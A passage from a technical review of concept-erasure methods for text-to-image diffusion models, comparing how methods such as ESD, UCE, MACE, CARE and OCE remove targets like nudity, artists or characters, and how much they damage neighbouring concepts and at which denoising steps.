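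Damage may correlate with embedding similarity because it spreads through the text embeddings, or because words with similar embeddings tend to name things that look alike and appear in the same photographs. The correlation can't separate these causes. Appearance may matter on its own in some methods. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasure methods guided by example pictures can suppress unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose with the target.

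*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) provides a better comparison between neighbours and controls. For each of the same 79 objects, it tests the five most similar objects, according to ChatGPT, and 15 random ones. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia generated 30 pictures per prompt and checked them with a classifier trained to recognise these objects. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4 did equally well on both groups, so a gap after erasure cannot come from one group being harder to generate.

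| Model | Random objects (%) | Similar objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| ESD | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 91.6 | 79.4 |

Similar objects lost three times as many points as random ones with ESD, five times as many with MACE and eight times as many with UCE. Preservation scores mean little without the corresponding erasure scores, as a fourth method, CA, shows. It barely affected either group, but the target still appeared in more than 80 percent of the pictures whose prompts named it.

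Artists again fared worse than objects, and the damage extended well beyond the artists most similar to the target. ESD lowered accuracy from 67.5 to 31.3 percent for random artists and from 68.7 to 20.0 percent for similar ones. An artist chosen at random from 40 mostly European painters may still have much in common with the target, so random selection is a weaker control here than it is for objects as different as a toaster and a giraffe.

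Preserved objects did much worse in SEE than in EMMA, even though both studies used the same objects and base model. ESD kept random objects at 87.8 percent in EMMA, while SEE found about 54 percent for everything outside the target. The prompts may explain some of this difference. EMMA's preserved prompts name a plain object, while 63 of SEE's 64 prompts per object include attributes, which the original model handled well but an edited one may not. SEE also erased targets such as "red car", which share a word with many of the prompts that should be preserved. Neither study tested these explanations. EMMA's figures are probably the better guide for someone who erases a plain object and then asks for another.

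### When an attribute moves to another object

Erasure can also change how a remaining object looks. SEE tests this with prompts such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", where the bench is the object to erase. An ideal edit would remove the bench and leave an ordinary bird. In one example, the model instead produced wooden birds, which the researchers call attribute leakage.

Some of this happens without any edit. In pictures from the original model, the automatic judges found the attribute on the second object 35 to 36 percent of the time. After erasure they found it there 52 to 62 percent of the time, an increase of 17 points for UCE and up to 26 for SPM. The attribute maps changed similarly. Before the edit, attention to "wooden" fell mainly on the bench, and afterwards it fell on the bird.

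Attributes may leak partly because erasure removes the bench but not the word "wooden", which then has no bench to apply to. But SPM leaked more attributes than RECE even though it left the described target in more pictures (33 percent versus 24 percent), the opposite of what we would expect if this were the whole explanation. Working out how much of the leakage reflects damage to the model would also require testing the original model on a comparable prompt without the noun.

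Leakage also depends on the type of attribute. Size had the highest rate after erasure, 67 to 76 percent across four methods, but it started at 55 percent. Colour rose more, from 20 percent to between 46 and 50 percent. Size is also hard to judge from a picture, because a doughnut has no fixed size at which it becomes "large". The results for colour are therefore more convincing.

In an unedited model, attention to the target's own name, such as "horse", concentrates on the horse if there is one and spreads across the picture if there isn't. Oddly, the study found nearly the reverse in the edited models. Attention to "horse" was scattered over the background and other irrelevant areas when erasure failed and the horse still appeared, but stayed concentrated when erasure succeeded. Methods that left more targets in the pictures also had more widely spread attention, and RECE was low on both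 measures.

One possible reason is that a failed edit disconnects the word "horse" from its usual region while the rest of the prompt still leads the model to draw a horse. The end-of-text vectors could have this effect, since they also contain information about the animal. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a correlation across six methods could have other causes. The results do show that a disturbed attention map is poor evidence of a successful erasure.

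### Counting, colours and positions after nudity removal

Leakage suggests that erasure can weaken a model's ability to combine things correctly, even in prompts far from the target. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17 versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 edited to remove nudity. They used harmless prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog", from two standard benchmarks that measure whether a model gets colours, numbers and spatial relations right.

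On the first benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, scores fell by an average of 41 percent for positions in the picture plane, 29 percent for colours and 23 percent for counting. Much of this drop comes from a few extreme methods, such as EraseDiff and Scissorhands, which hardly produce usable pictures. The median method lost 31 percent on positions, 15 percent on colours and less than 5 percent on counting, so counting was fairly robust under most edits.

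Position scores should also be interpreted carefully because the original model was already bad at placing objects. It scored 0.117 out of 1 on that part of the benchmark. On the second benchmark, GenEval, it placed objects correctly in only 3.3 percent of pictures, so UCE's 38.5 percent relative loss is a fall from 3.3 to 2.0 percent.

The effect is clearer when models have to draw two objects together. The original model drew both in 35 percent of pictures, compared with 27 percent after UCE, 24 percent after ESD and 20 percent after AdvUnlearn. All three edited models still drew single objects more than 90 percent of the time, so a test using only single-object prompts would have missed this loss. The counting score on GenEval fell from 28 to 21 percent with ESD, but rose slightly with SPM and with ACE, which is designed to resist later attempts to edit the concept back in.

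Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested the concepts closest to the target. They took 200 prompts that had produced nudity and had ChatGPT remove the nudity from each, so that "a naked man" became "a man". A question-answering model then scored how well the pictures matched the rewritten prompts. The table shows these results alongside the average change on T2I-CompBench++ and the FID, calculated here against real pictures. Lower FID is better, and the original model's was 17.9.

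| Method | Nudity removed | Change in combining things | Change on rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 18.0 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.3 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.1 |

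In the paper's results, stronger erasure did not always come with a greater loss of the ability to combine things. ACE removed nearly all nudity with no average loss on the benchmark, and UCE removed more nudity than MACE while doing much less damage. The main text, which calls the damage "neither uniform nor inevitable", is therefore more accurate than the abstract, which describes a consistent trade-off.

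For ACE, MACE and AdvUnlearn, scores fell more on the rewritten prompts than on the general ones. This is consistent with damage to neighbouring concepts, although the two scores use different scales and prompts. The drop barely showed in FID. AdvUnlearn lost nearly two-thirds of its score on the rewritten prompts, while its FID rose by only 0.6.

Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest that edits cause these losses because concepts share the same parts of cross-attention, but they did not measure any overlap. Some of the worst results look more like a general breakdown of the model than damage limited to the neighbours of nudity. SalUn and Scissorhands often drew the same brick wall for different prompts, and EraseDiff put a generic figure in the centre whatever position the prompt specified.

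### How far to trust the judges

Almost all of these figures depend on an automatic evaluator, often CLIP. This is a problem because CLIP has entanglements of its own and also supplies the text embeddings for Stable Diffusion v1.4. An evaluator that places lynxes close to cats may incorrectly score images of neighbouring concepts, which matter most here.

EraseBench's detailed results show signs of this. CLIP recognised "goat" in only 37 percent of the original model's pictures of goats, but recognised "Nubian goat" in 98 percent of the pictures generated from that name. The model can clearly draw goats, so the most likely explanation is that CLIP gave many plain goats a more specific label. Accuracy on seals rose from 53 to 74 percent after UCE had supposedly erased the concept.

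In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested automatic evaluation methods on pictures whose content was already known. When CLIP had to choose between two descriptions, it was right about 99 percent of the time for generated pictures of churches and parachutes, 87 percent for Van Gogh's style and 78 percent for nudity. However, the alternative to "church" was "bird", and those are much easier to tell apart than a lynx and a cat. The raw CLIP score, which involves no choice between descriptions, did worse. For both nudity and Van Gogh, the scores of pictures generated with the target in the prompt overlapped heavily with the scores of pictures generated without it.

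Those pictures came from an unedited model. Wei and colleagues also checked three judges against hand labels on pictures from edited models, using prompts for bicycles, backpacks, cats and fire hydrants. CLIP's labels matched the human ones 96.5 percent of the time on the original model's pictures, but only about half the time after ESD, UCE or MACE had erased the target. Agreement fell from 97 to 68 percent for their trained object classifier, and from 100 to 37 percent for ShareGPT4V, a model that describes pictures in words. Erasure often leaves half-formed or ambiguous objects, which are hard to label. The check covered only prompts for the erased targets, but a damaged neighbour, such as a tiger, may well be just as hard to label.

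A classifier's accuracy can also fall even when a person would clearly recognise the concept, as *TILDE* (2026) points out. The paper uses a vision-language model as its main judge and also reports CLIP scores, partly so that others can compare the results with earlier work. Vision-language models make mistakes too. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that two of them were right about known pictures 83 to 85 percent of the time for Disney characters and 76 to 83 percent for artistic styles.

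When several judges agree, it is less likely that a quirk of one model produced the result, but they can still make the same mistake on an ambiguous picture. The four judges in SEE (CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures) differed by less than three points on preserved concepts for every method. *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that replacing its judge with other vision-language models changed the main results by at most 2 percent and did not change the ranking of methods.

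Amara and colleagues' second judge, Gecko, is more informative because it breaks a prompt into questions and answers each from the picture. For concepts that looked like the target, Gecko detected the named object in 89 percent of the original model's pictures, 83 percent after AdvUnlearn, 80 percent after UCE and 67 percent after MACE. The ranking differs from the earlier table, where UCE did far less damage to similar objects than AdvUnlearn, and the choice of targets seems to explain this more than the choice of judge. Gecko scored only four targets, and the objects among them were cat, goat and goldfish. For the relatives of "cat" and "goat" in the supplement, CLIP's accuracy puts the models in the same order as Gecko, averaging 87 percent for the original, 75 percent for AdvUnlearn, 67 percent for UCE and 64 percent for MACE.

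The disagreement over artists is harder to resolve. EraseBench, which used CLIP as the judge, found that UCE preserved similar artists best, at 61 percent, followed by MACE at 49 and ESD at 40. Wei and colleagues used a classifier trained on 129 styles and found 58 percent for MACE, 30 for UCE and 20 for ESD, even though the original model scored almost exactly the same in both studies. The studies also used different artists and settings, so the judge may not be the only reason for the difference. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of style classifier misses many generated pictures in Van Gogh's style, so it is poorly suited to settling the disagreement. Both studies found that erasing one artist makes the model worse at similar artists' styles, but neither is a safe basis for ranking the methods.

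## Erasure experiments at chosen steps: early or late

The erasure methods compared so far mostly act throughout generation. Several newer ones are meant to remove the target with less damage by acting at only some denoising steps, but their designers disagree about which steps. Some intervene only at the beginning and find that starting later leaves the target in the picture. Others leave the beginning alone because they think changing it ruins the picture.

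### Acting on the first steps

In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) erase concepts during sampling without changing the model's weights. Their method takes the value vectors computed from the prompt and subtracts the part that points towards the target. To find out when this matters, they erased Snoopy from FLUX and varied which of the 30 sampling steps used the subtraction. Applying it in steps 1 to 6 removed Snoopy whether or not it continued afterwards, but starting after step 6 did not reliably remove him. Pictures of SpongeBob, a neighbour, kept their details when the subtraction was limited to the early steps. The evidence is a grid of sample pictures, without success rates.

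Zhou and colleagues then adopted steps 1 to 6 as their setting. Erasing Snoopy lowered his CLIP score from 28.1 to 20.1. For the damage to other concepts they used FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. An image-recognition network turns every picture in the two sets into a list of features, and the calculation uses the average μ and the covariance Σ of each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

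Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the typical picture changes and the second when the variety of pictures changes, so two identical sets score 0. The FID between pictures from before and after the erasure was 17 for both Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob and 9 for dogs. For ESD, applied to the same model, it was 103, 133 and 70 respectively. The two methods differ in much more than their choice of steps, but the low scores show that an edit to the early steps can leave neighbours largely intact.

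Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, provide scores for each stretch of steps. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, again during sampling. In each cross-attention head, the value matrix and the output matrix multiply into a single matrix W, which they split into separate components:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each component responds to one pattern in the text, uᵢ, and adds one pattern, vᵢ, to the image features with strength σᵢ. An existing method, spectral nullification, finds the 20 percent of components that respond most to the difference between prompts with and without the target, and switches them off at every step. Bandara and colleagues instead switched them off during one stretch of steps at a time. They then tested the model on prompts from P4D, a collection designed to make protected models produce nudity, and measured general damage by the CLIP score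 on 1,000 ordinary captions.

| Steps with the edit (of 30) | Attacks that still produced nudity | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 37.9% | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 57.6% | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 63.2% | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 67.4% | 31.12 |
| All | 18.5% | 30.64 |

Erasing during the first five steps removed the most nudity and lowered the CLIP score the least. The later stretches are twice as long, but length doesn't explain the difference, because per step, erasing in the last stretch lowered the CLIP score three times as much as in the first and removed less than a twentieth as much nudity. These figures are averages over ordinary captions, and the experiment did not test neighbours of nudity, such as people in swimwear.

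Cross-attention measurements suggest why the early steps matter so much. Bandara and colleagues recorded how much adding the target to a prompt changed the cross-attention output at each step. For twelve kinds of harmful content, including nudity and violence, half of the total change had occurred by step 4.2 on average. Objects reached that point at step 6.3 and styles at step 8.7, and the order was the same in SDXL.

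They use this signal to decide how strongly to suppress the target at each step. Let rₜ be the strength of suppression, cₜ the size of the target's signal and g the size of the other signals that the edit also weakens. The aim is to keep the damage, Σ rₜ²g², as small as possible while removing at least a set amount of the target, Σ rₜcₜ ≥ R. Setting the derivative to zero gives

rₜ = λcₜ / (2g²)

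where λ is a constant chosen to meet the requirement. If g stays roughly constant, suppression should be proportional to the target's signal, so most of it falls early. In the measurements, g² varied by about 9 percent around its mean and the target's signal by 67 percent. The resulting method let through only 10.9 percent of the attacks, with a CLIP score of 31.37. The formula accounts for the better CLIP score, but not for why a weaker edit removed more nudity than switching the components off throughout.

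### Sparing the first steps

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, started from an experiment that involves no training. They generated pictures with ordinary guidance and reversed it partway, so that the prompt began to push the picture away from what it described:

ε̃ = ε_θ(xₜ) + s · sgn(t − t′) · [ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε_θ(xₜ)]

Here s is the guidance scale, and sgn is +1 before the switch at t′ and −1 from then on. The steps count down from 50 to 1. Switching at step 35, after 15 steps, left the pictures looking natural but removed an attribute the prompt asked for. For example, a doctor became a model, and a man became a woman. Switching at step 45 destroyed the structure of the picture, and switching at step 25 changed only fine details. The evidence for these results, too, is sample pictures.

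Their method, ANT, trains this behaviour into the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) follows a similar plan. Before the switch, the loss keeps the prediction for the target close to the original model's guided prediction. After the switch, it moves the prediction towards the reversed one, as ESD does at every step. Two further terms preserve the promptless prediction.

Li and colleagues tested the design by erasing 100 celebrities and running a face recogniser on pictures of 100 other celebrities. The original model's pictures of those others were recognisable 93.9 percent of the time.

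| Training | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Erasure at later steps only | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| The same, with early predictions for the target tied to the original | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| Full method | 4.3% | 88.1% |

Restricting the erasure to later steps saved only three points. Most of the improvement came from the terms that specify what the model should leave unchanged. Li and colleagues suspect that late-only training still disturbed the early predictions, because every step uses the same weights. Among these studies, only theirs compares step ranges and reports success rates for neighbours, and it did not test erasure only at early steps.

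Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, tried early-only training. They used ESD to erase nudity, training on all steps, on the first 70 percent or on the last 70 percent. They did the same with their own method, KSCU (Key Step Concept Unlearning), which uses ESD's reversed target but also varies the wording of the prompt and corrects the promptless prediction. KSCU normally trains on the last 70 percent of steps, or the last 50 percent for styles, and its starting point moves later as training proceeds.

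They counted how many of 575 nude regions a detector no longer found. FID here compares pictures generated from 30,000 ordinary captions with real photographs, so even an unedited model does not score 0. Li and colleagues measured an FID of 14.0 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 in a similar test.

| Steps trained | Nudity removed, ESD | FID, ESD | Nudity removed, KSCU | FID, KSCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
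| All | 88.2% | 15.4 | 96.0% | 18.8 |
| First 70% | 90.4% | 69.7 | 91.1% | 15.6 |
| First 80% | – | – | 92.1% | 14.1 |
| Last 80% | – | – | 96.1% | 14.3 |
| Last 70% | 85.9% | 15.2 | 96.5% | 14.1 |
| Last 60% | – | – | 79.7% | 15.7 |

ESD trained on all steps, including the early ones, had an FID of 15.4, so training on early steps cannot by itself explain the 69.7. The damage may have come from leaving out the late steps, since early-only training changes the shared weights but does nothing to keep the late predictions under control. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their own method scored 15.6 when restricted to the same 70 percent, so the damage also depends on the rest of the training recipe.

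Adding KSCU's schedule to three existing methods gave smaller and more believable gains. FID fell from 15.4 to 15.0 for ESD, from 19.8 to 17.5 for EDiff and from 18.1 to 15.2 for Scissorhands, while the amount of nudity removed changed by between −1.2 and +2.3 points. But FID on ordinary captions is weak evidence about neighbouring concepts. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects drawn in many styles, a classifier recognised the other objects 98.2 percent of the time after KSCU and 97.4 percent after ESD. It recognised other styles 93.2 percent of the time after KSCU and 86.9 percent after ESD. ESD did little damage to other objects, so KSCU had little room to improve on it there. Sparing the early steps may have helped with styles, but KSCU also differs from ESD in other ways.

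### Changing the prompt partway

Perhaps no single range of steps suits every concept. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) looked for the right range by switching prompts during generation, as Sammani and colleagues did, but between two specific alternatives. When "red apple" replaced "green apple" after 5 of 30 steps, the apple stayed green. When "dog" replaced "fox" halfway through, the picture still became a dog. The paper shows only one series of pictures for each pair, so the exact steps may vary with the starting noise.

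The result matters for SPARE because this method erases a concept by overwriting it with another. Given the target's name, the model learns to make the predictions that a frozen copy makes for the replacement concept. Mola and colleagues reasoned that training should concentrate on the steps where the two concepts diverge. They tested this on seven pairs of styles, with only 50 training updates per version, and counted how many pictures a classifier still assigned to the erased style.

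Training on the noisier 60 percent of noise levels (the early steps) left the old style in 55 percent of pictures on average, and training on the less noisy 60 percent (the late steps) left it in 45 percent. Late training removed the old style more often for five pairs, and early training did for two. Training on every level left the style in 37 percent of pictures, and training on a range chosen for each pair by prompt switching left it in 31 percent. With so few updates, these figures reflect how fast a style disappears, and they do not include damage to other styles.

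For celebrities, the best range of noise levels depended on the replacement. It was 300 to 900 out of 1,000 for overwriting Angelina Jolie with Vin Diesel, and 100 to 600, which is later in generation, for overwriting her with Jennifer Lopez. This fits the theory of split times, in which the time when two concepts separate depends on the pair. But the benefit was tiny, as the chosen range lowered the CLIP similarity to the erased person by less than 0.01 in every case compared with training on all levels.

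So the steps that determine whether an image shows Angelina Jolie depend on what it would show instead. An erasure method that pushes away from a target without specifying a replacement leaves open which alternative the image will move towards, and therefore which steps matter most.

### Why the studies disagree

The papers disagree partly because they use "early" and "late" differently. ANT's switch points are 43 for nudity, 40 for celebrities and 47 for styles. If these count down over the same 50 steps used to generate the pictures, what Li and colleagues call "mid-to-late" begins after 7, 10 and 3 steps respectively. Uni-AdaVD's early window covers the first 20 percent of generation, so ANT would start where Uni-AdaVD stops for celebrities, and the two would overlap for styles. Most of KSCU's "first 70 percent" would count as mid-to-late in ANT. Models also space their noise levels differently,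 so the first fifth of the steps may not cover the same noise levels in FLUX as in Stable Diffusion.

The results still conflict. Zhou and colleagues could not reliably erase Snoopy by starting 20 percent of the way through, but KSCU removed nearly all nudity after training that started 30 percent of the way through.

The best-supported explanation is that the first method changes activations during sampling and the second changes weights. If a sampling edit begins at step 7, the first six steps run as before. Training on steps 7 to 30 changes weights that the model also uses at steps 1 to 6, so its behaviour can change at those steps too. KSCU's results fit this explanation well, since training on the first 70 percent of steps removed 91 percent of the nudity without any training on the last 30 percent. ANT's results also fit, since its late-only version did not protect other celebrities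 much better than training on all steps did.

In a more extreme case, KSCU replaced the Eiffel Tower with a highway. According to the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper, erasing a single landmark or person involves training on only the last 20 percent of steps, but the main text gives 70 percent for everything except styles, so the setting is uncertain. If the appendix is right, training only on the final steps changed the main object in the picture, even though unedited models determine that object much earlier.

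An edit's effect also depends on whether it only removes the target word's influence or steers the image away from the target. Zhang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "naked woman" for the first few of 50 steps and then let it continue without a prompt. Five prompted steps could be enough to produce explicit nudity. By then the noisy image contains enough of the target for the model to complete it, so removing the word's influence afterwards achieves little, as Bandara and colleagues found. Reversed guidance can still work later because it steers the image away from the target. This distinction explains ANT's experiment with unedited weights, in which a change after 15 steps could still turn a doctor into a model. It explains Uni-AdaVD less well, since that method's strength setting allows it to subtract more than the target's entire component.

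The distinction between whole objects and details has less support. It would fit Snoopy, who needed early action, and ANT's changes of age and occupation, which came later. But the colour of an apple is a detail and settles very early, and the studies disagree about whether to act early or late on nudity. They also disagree about broad categories. Bandara and colleagues found that the signal for styles lasts longest, and KSCU starts latest for styles, while ANT starts earliest for them.

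The choice of measure explains some of the results. With ESD, training only on the early steps removed slightly more nudity than training only on the late ones, but gave a far worse FID. In the sampling experiments, the early steps did better on both measures. What counts as damage also differs. Li and colleagues worry about the picture that appears when someone asks for an erased cat, which may contain artefacts. An FID computed from ordinary captions barely reflects those. Scores also vary between laboratories. ANT's FID after erasing nudity was 14.4 in its own paper and 25.4 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

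An experiment to separate these explanations would have to use one model and one target, apply both kinds of edit over the same steps, and count successes for neighbours. None of these studies did that. The theory of speciation predicts that early edits harm neighbours most, because a noisy horse and a noisy donkey look alike. The three points that ANT gained by moving erasure later weakly support this. Uni-AdaVD's small effect on dogs and SpongeBob shows that an edit can use the prompt to determine when to apply, even if it can't use the image.

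### Is late intervention necessary?

Zhang and colleagues make a much stronger claim than their experiments support. They write that their theory "rigidly proves" that erasure must stay in the later steps. The proof treats an image as a sum of spatial frequencies, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high ones for fine detail. It assumes that the frequencies are independent Gaussian variables and that their power S falls as frequency rises. The best estimate of the clean image then multiplies each frequency by

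H = f(t)S / (1 + f(t)S)

where f(t) is the ratio of signal to noise, which rises during generation. Suppose that S is 100 for a broad shape and 1 for a fine detail. When f is 0.01, the model recovers half of the shape and 1 percent of the detail. When f is 1, it recovers 99 percent and 50 percent. Low frequencies do emerge first, and that part of the argument is sound under its assumptions.

Applying this result to erasure requires an assumption, because the proof does not show that "nudity" or "horse" lies in the high frequencies. A horse differs from a castle in its broad shape as well as its texture. The model is also a single Gaussian distribution, with one peak and no classes, so it cannot describe how a trajectory leads to one concept rather than another.

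Zhang and colleagues' results also count against the conclusion. If nudity were inaccessible at early steps, five prompted steps could not ensure that it appears. KSCU trained on the first 80 percent of steps had the same FID as the recommended version, 14.1, but removed 92.1 percent of the nudity rather than 96.5 percent. Starting late also has a drawback, since shortening the window from the last 70 to the last 60 percent of steps lowered removal by almost 17 percentage points. Late training may often be a good choice, but the sampling methods show that it isn't necessary.

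### Do early disturbances grow exponentially?

By contrast, Han and colleagues claim in *GrOCE* that disturbances at early steps grow exponentially as denoising continues. If so, even a slight early edit could produce a very different picture.

The two-class model used earlier shows when this could happen. Suppose that each class has variance 1 and that, at the current noise level, their centres lie at −m and +m. A sampler that adds no fresh noise moves a point x along the line between them at the rate

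m · tanh(mx)

Close to the midpoint this is about m²x, so a small displacement grows exponentially, at a rate that rises as the noise falls. From the start of generation, it grows by a factor of e^(m²/2), which is about 1.6 at the split time, where m = 1, and 90 by m = 3. This holds only for a trajectory that stays near the midpoint. Well inside one class, tanh is almost flat, so two nearby trajectories move at nearly the same speed and the gap between them stops growing. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, a displacement near the midpoint shrinks until m reaches about 0.7.

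In this model, early disturbances greatly affect pictures that could still end up showing either of two concepts, but have very little effect on the rest. A real network has many more directions in which errors could grow, so the calculation can't rule out the general claim.

The experiments show no sign of runaway damage. In Bandara and colleagues' test, the effects of editing the first five steps had the most time to grow, yet this edit lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions the least. Editing the four stretches separately lowered the score by a total of 0.92, and editing all the steps together lowered it by 0.90, so early damage did not compound with later damage either. However, the disturbances differed in size, and a CLIP score would miss many changes in layout. A direct test would add the same small disturbance at different steps and track its effect on the finished picture, both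 for prompts that name the target's neighbours and for unrelated prompts.

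## Erasure experiments that try to spare the neighbours

An erasure method also has to choose what to remove, and a two-dimensional example shows why this is difficult. Let the target's vector be (1, 0) and a neighbour's be (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. The obvious edit is to delete the target's direction by setting the first number of every vector to zero. This removes the target, but it also reduces the neighbour to (0, 0.6), cutting its squared length from 1 to 0.36, a loss of 64 percent.

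A more careful edit deletes only the part of the target that lies at right angles to the neighbour:

(1, 0) − 0.8 · (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The neighbour has no component in this direction, so it does not change. The target becomes (0.64, 0.48) and keeps 64 percent of its squared length.

Both figures are 64 percent because each is the square of the cosine. If two vectors of length 1 meet at an angle θ, the part of each that lies along the other has length cos θ, so by Pythagoras' theorem it accounts for cos²θ of the squared length. The first edit removes that part of the neighbour, and the second leaves that part of the target in place. Both figures would be 25 percent with a cosine of 0.5, and 92 percent with the cosine of 0.96 between the earlier toy vectors for "horse" and "donkey".

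Deleting a compromise direction can give a better trade-off than either extreme. For example, deleting (2, −1) removes 80 percent of the target's squared length and only 20 percent of the neighbour's.

The careful edit reduces the target's vector to (0.64, 0.48), which is exactly 0.8 times the neighbour's vector, so a prompt for the target would tend to produce the neighbour. If the target were a breed of dog, the erasure would pass a test with a breed classifier, but a person might see much the same dog in the picture as before.

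The squared cosine determines how much of a neighbour is lost when an edit deletes one direction from every vector. A stronger edit can send the target to zero and leave the neighbour unchanged, but it makes larger changes to other words. An edit can also depend on its input and leave some vectors unchanged.

### Deleting a direction from the value vectors

Uni-AdaVD, the sampling method that Zhou and colleagues used to erase Snoopy from FLUX, performs the first of these edits on the prompt's value vectors. For a value vector v and the target's value vector v̂, it computes

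v′ = v − δ · (v̂ · v)/(v̂ · v̂) · v̂

With δ = 1, this deletes the part of v that points along v̂. To erase several targets, the method builds a set of directions at right angles to one another that span the targets, then deletes the part of v along each direction. Zhou and colleagues chose value vectors because swapping them between a "cat" prompt and a "dog" prompt in FLUX changed the animal in the picture, whereas swapping the keys changed little.

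The neighbours' protection comes mostly from δ, which varies with the similarity between the two vectors:

δ = s / (1 + exp(−p · (cos(v̂, v) − ε)))

Here s sets the maximum strength, ε is a threshold and p controls how sharply the edit switches on around that threshold. For example, with s = 1, p = 50 and ε = 0.9, δ is 0.993 for the target, which has a similarity of 1, and 0.007 for the neighbour at 0.8. The neighbour loses about 1 percent of its squared length instead of 64 percent. But the gate controls only whether the edit is applied, and doesn't separate what the two concepts share. A paraphrase of the target that also had a similarity of 0.8 would also be left almost unedited.

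The best threshold differs between layers, so Uni-AdaVD sets a separate threshold for each one, based on how far apart the target and other concepts are in that layer. Its predecessor, AdaVD, used the same threshold for every layer. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, Uni-AdaVD reduced the number of nude regions found by a detector from 406 to 26, while AdaVD reduced it to 95. But Uni-AdaVD was worse at preserving other content, with an FID on ordinary captions of 17.2, compared with 11.1 for AdaVD.

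Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, keep AdaVD's gate and change the direction instead. Their method, CARE, takes the value vectors of a few concepts to protect, six by default, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix B. It then replaces the target's vector t with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where M is the number of protected concepts and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie along directions in which the protected vectors are large. A very large γ swamps this correction and restores AdaVD's direction, while a very small one leaves only the part of t at right angles to every protected vector. If the neighbour in the opening example is the only protected concept, γ = 0.6 gives the compromise direction (2, −1).

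When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion v1.4, Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.5 to 19.4, slightly lower than the 20.3 with AdaVD. The table shows the effect on other characters and on dogs, whose CLIP scores should stay close to the original model's. FID here compares pictures from before and after the edit.

| Prompt | FID, AdaVD | FID, CARE | CLIP, original | CLIP, AdaVD | CLIP, CARE |
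|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 5.7 | 4.4 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| SpongeBob | 8.6 | 7.4 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| Pikachu | 5.8 | 4.7 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 25.9 |
| Dog | 2.3 | 2.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.2 |

CARE preserved everything better than AdaVD as measured by FID, but its CLIP scores indicate damage to the three characters, while AdaVD's do not. These results are hard to reconcile, because pictures that match SpongeBob much less well should also differ more from the original model's pictures. When the researchers erased Mickey Mouse along with Snoopy, SpongeBob scored 27.2, so the low score in the table may be an error. The paper treats these CLIP scores as secondary and does not discuss the drop.

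Erasing both characters also showed the trade-off. Mickey's CLIP score fell only to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD, while FID for the remaining concepts improved. Part of that improvement probably came from erasing less.

The evidence from celebrities is better, because Upman and colleagues ran both methods in the same small test. Erasing Bruce Lee with AdaVD lowered his CLIP score to 19.0 and gave an FID of 11.7 for Tom Cruise. CARE with γ = 0.2 did better on both measures, at 17.2 and 6.5. With γ at 0.1 or below, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was about 30, close to that of the unedited model. The formula changes the direction gradually, but the pictures seem to switch from one identity to another once enough of the target has been removed.

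CARE works best when the protected concepts are not very close to the target, because protecting a close neighbour also keeps more of the target, as the geometry suggests. When the researchers protected people similar to Bruce Lee, his score fell only to 22.9. This example does not show why Tom Cruise's FID also worsened, to 10.0.

### Rotating the weights

UCE and similar methods add a correction to the cross-attention weights. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that this disturbs too much at once, because it changes the lengths of the columns of the weight matrix W, which they call neurons, as well as their directions and the angles between them. Their method, OCE, multiplies W by a matrix P with PᵀP = I, which can only rotate or reflect. In its simplest form, OCE looks for the P that minimises

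‖PWC₁ − WC∗‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖²

The columns of C₁ are embeddings of the targets, those of C∗ are their anchors and those of C₀ are concepts to preserve. The first term moves each target's output to its anchor's, and the second holds the preserved outputs still. The solution needs no training. One computes

M = W(C∗C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)Wᵀ

splits it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, and sets P = UVᵀ. The full method replaces the exact matching of targets to anchors with a looser condition on the subspaces they span, which reduces conflicts when there are many targets.

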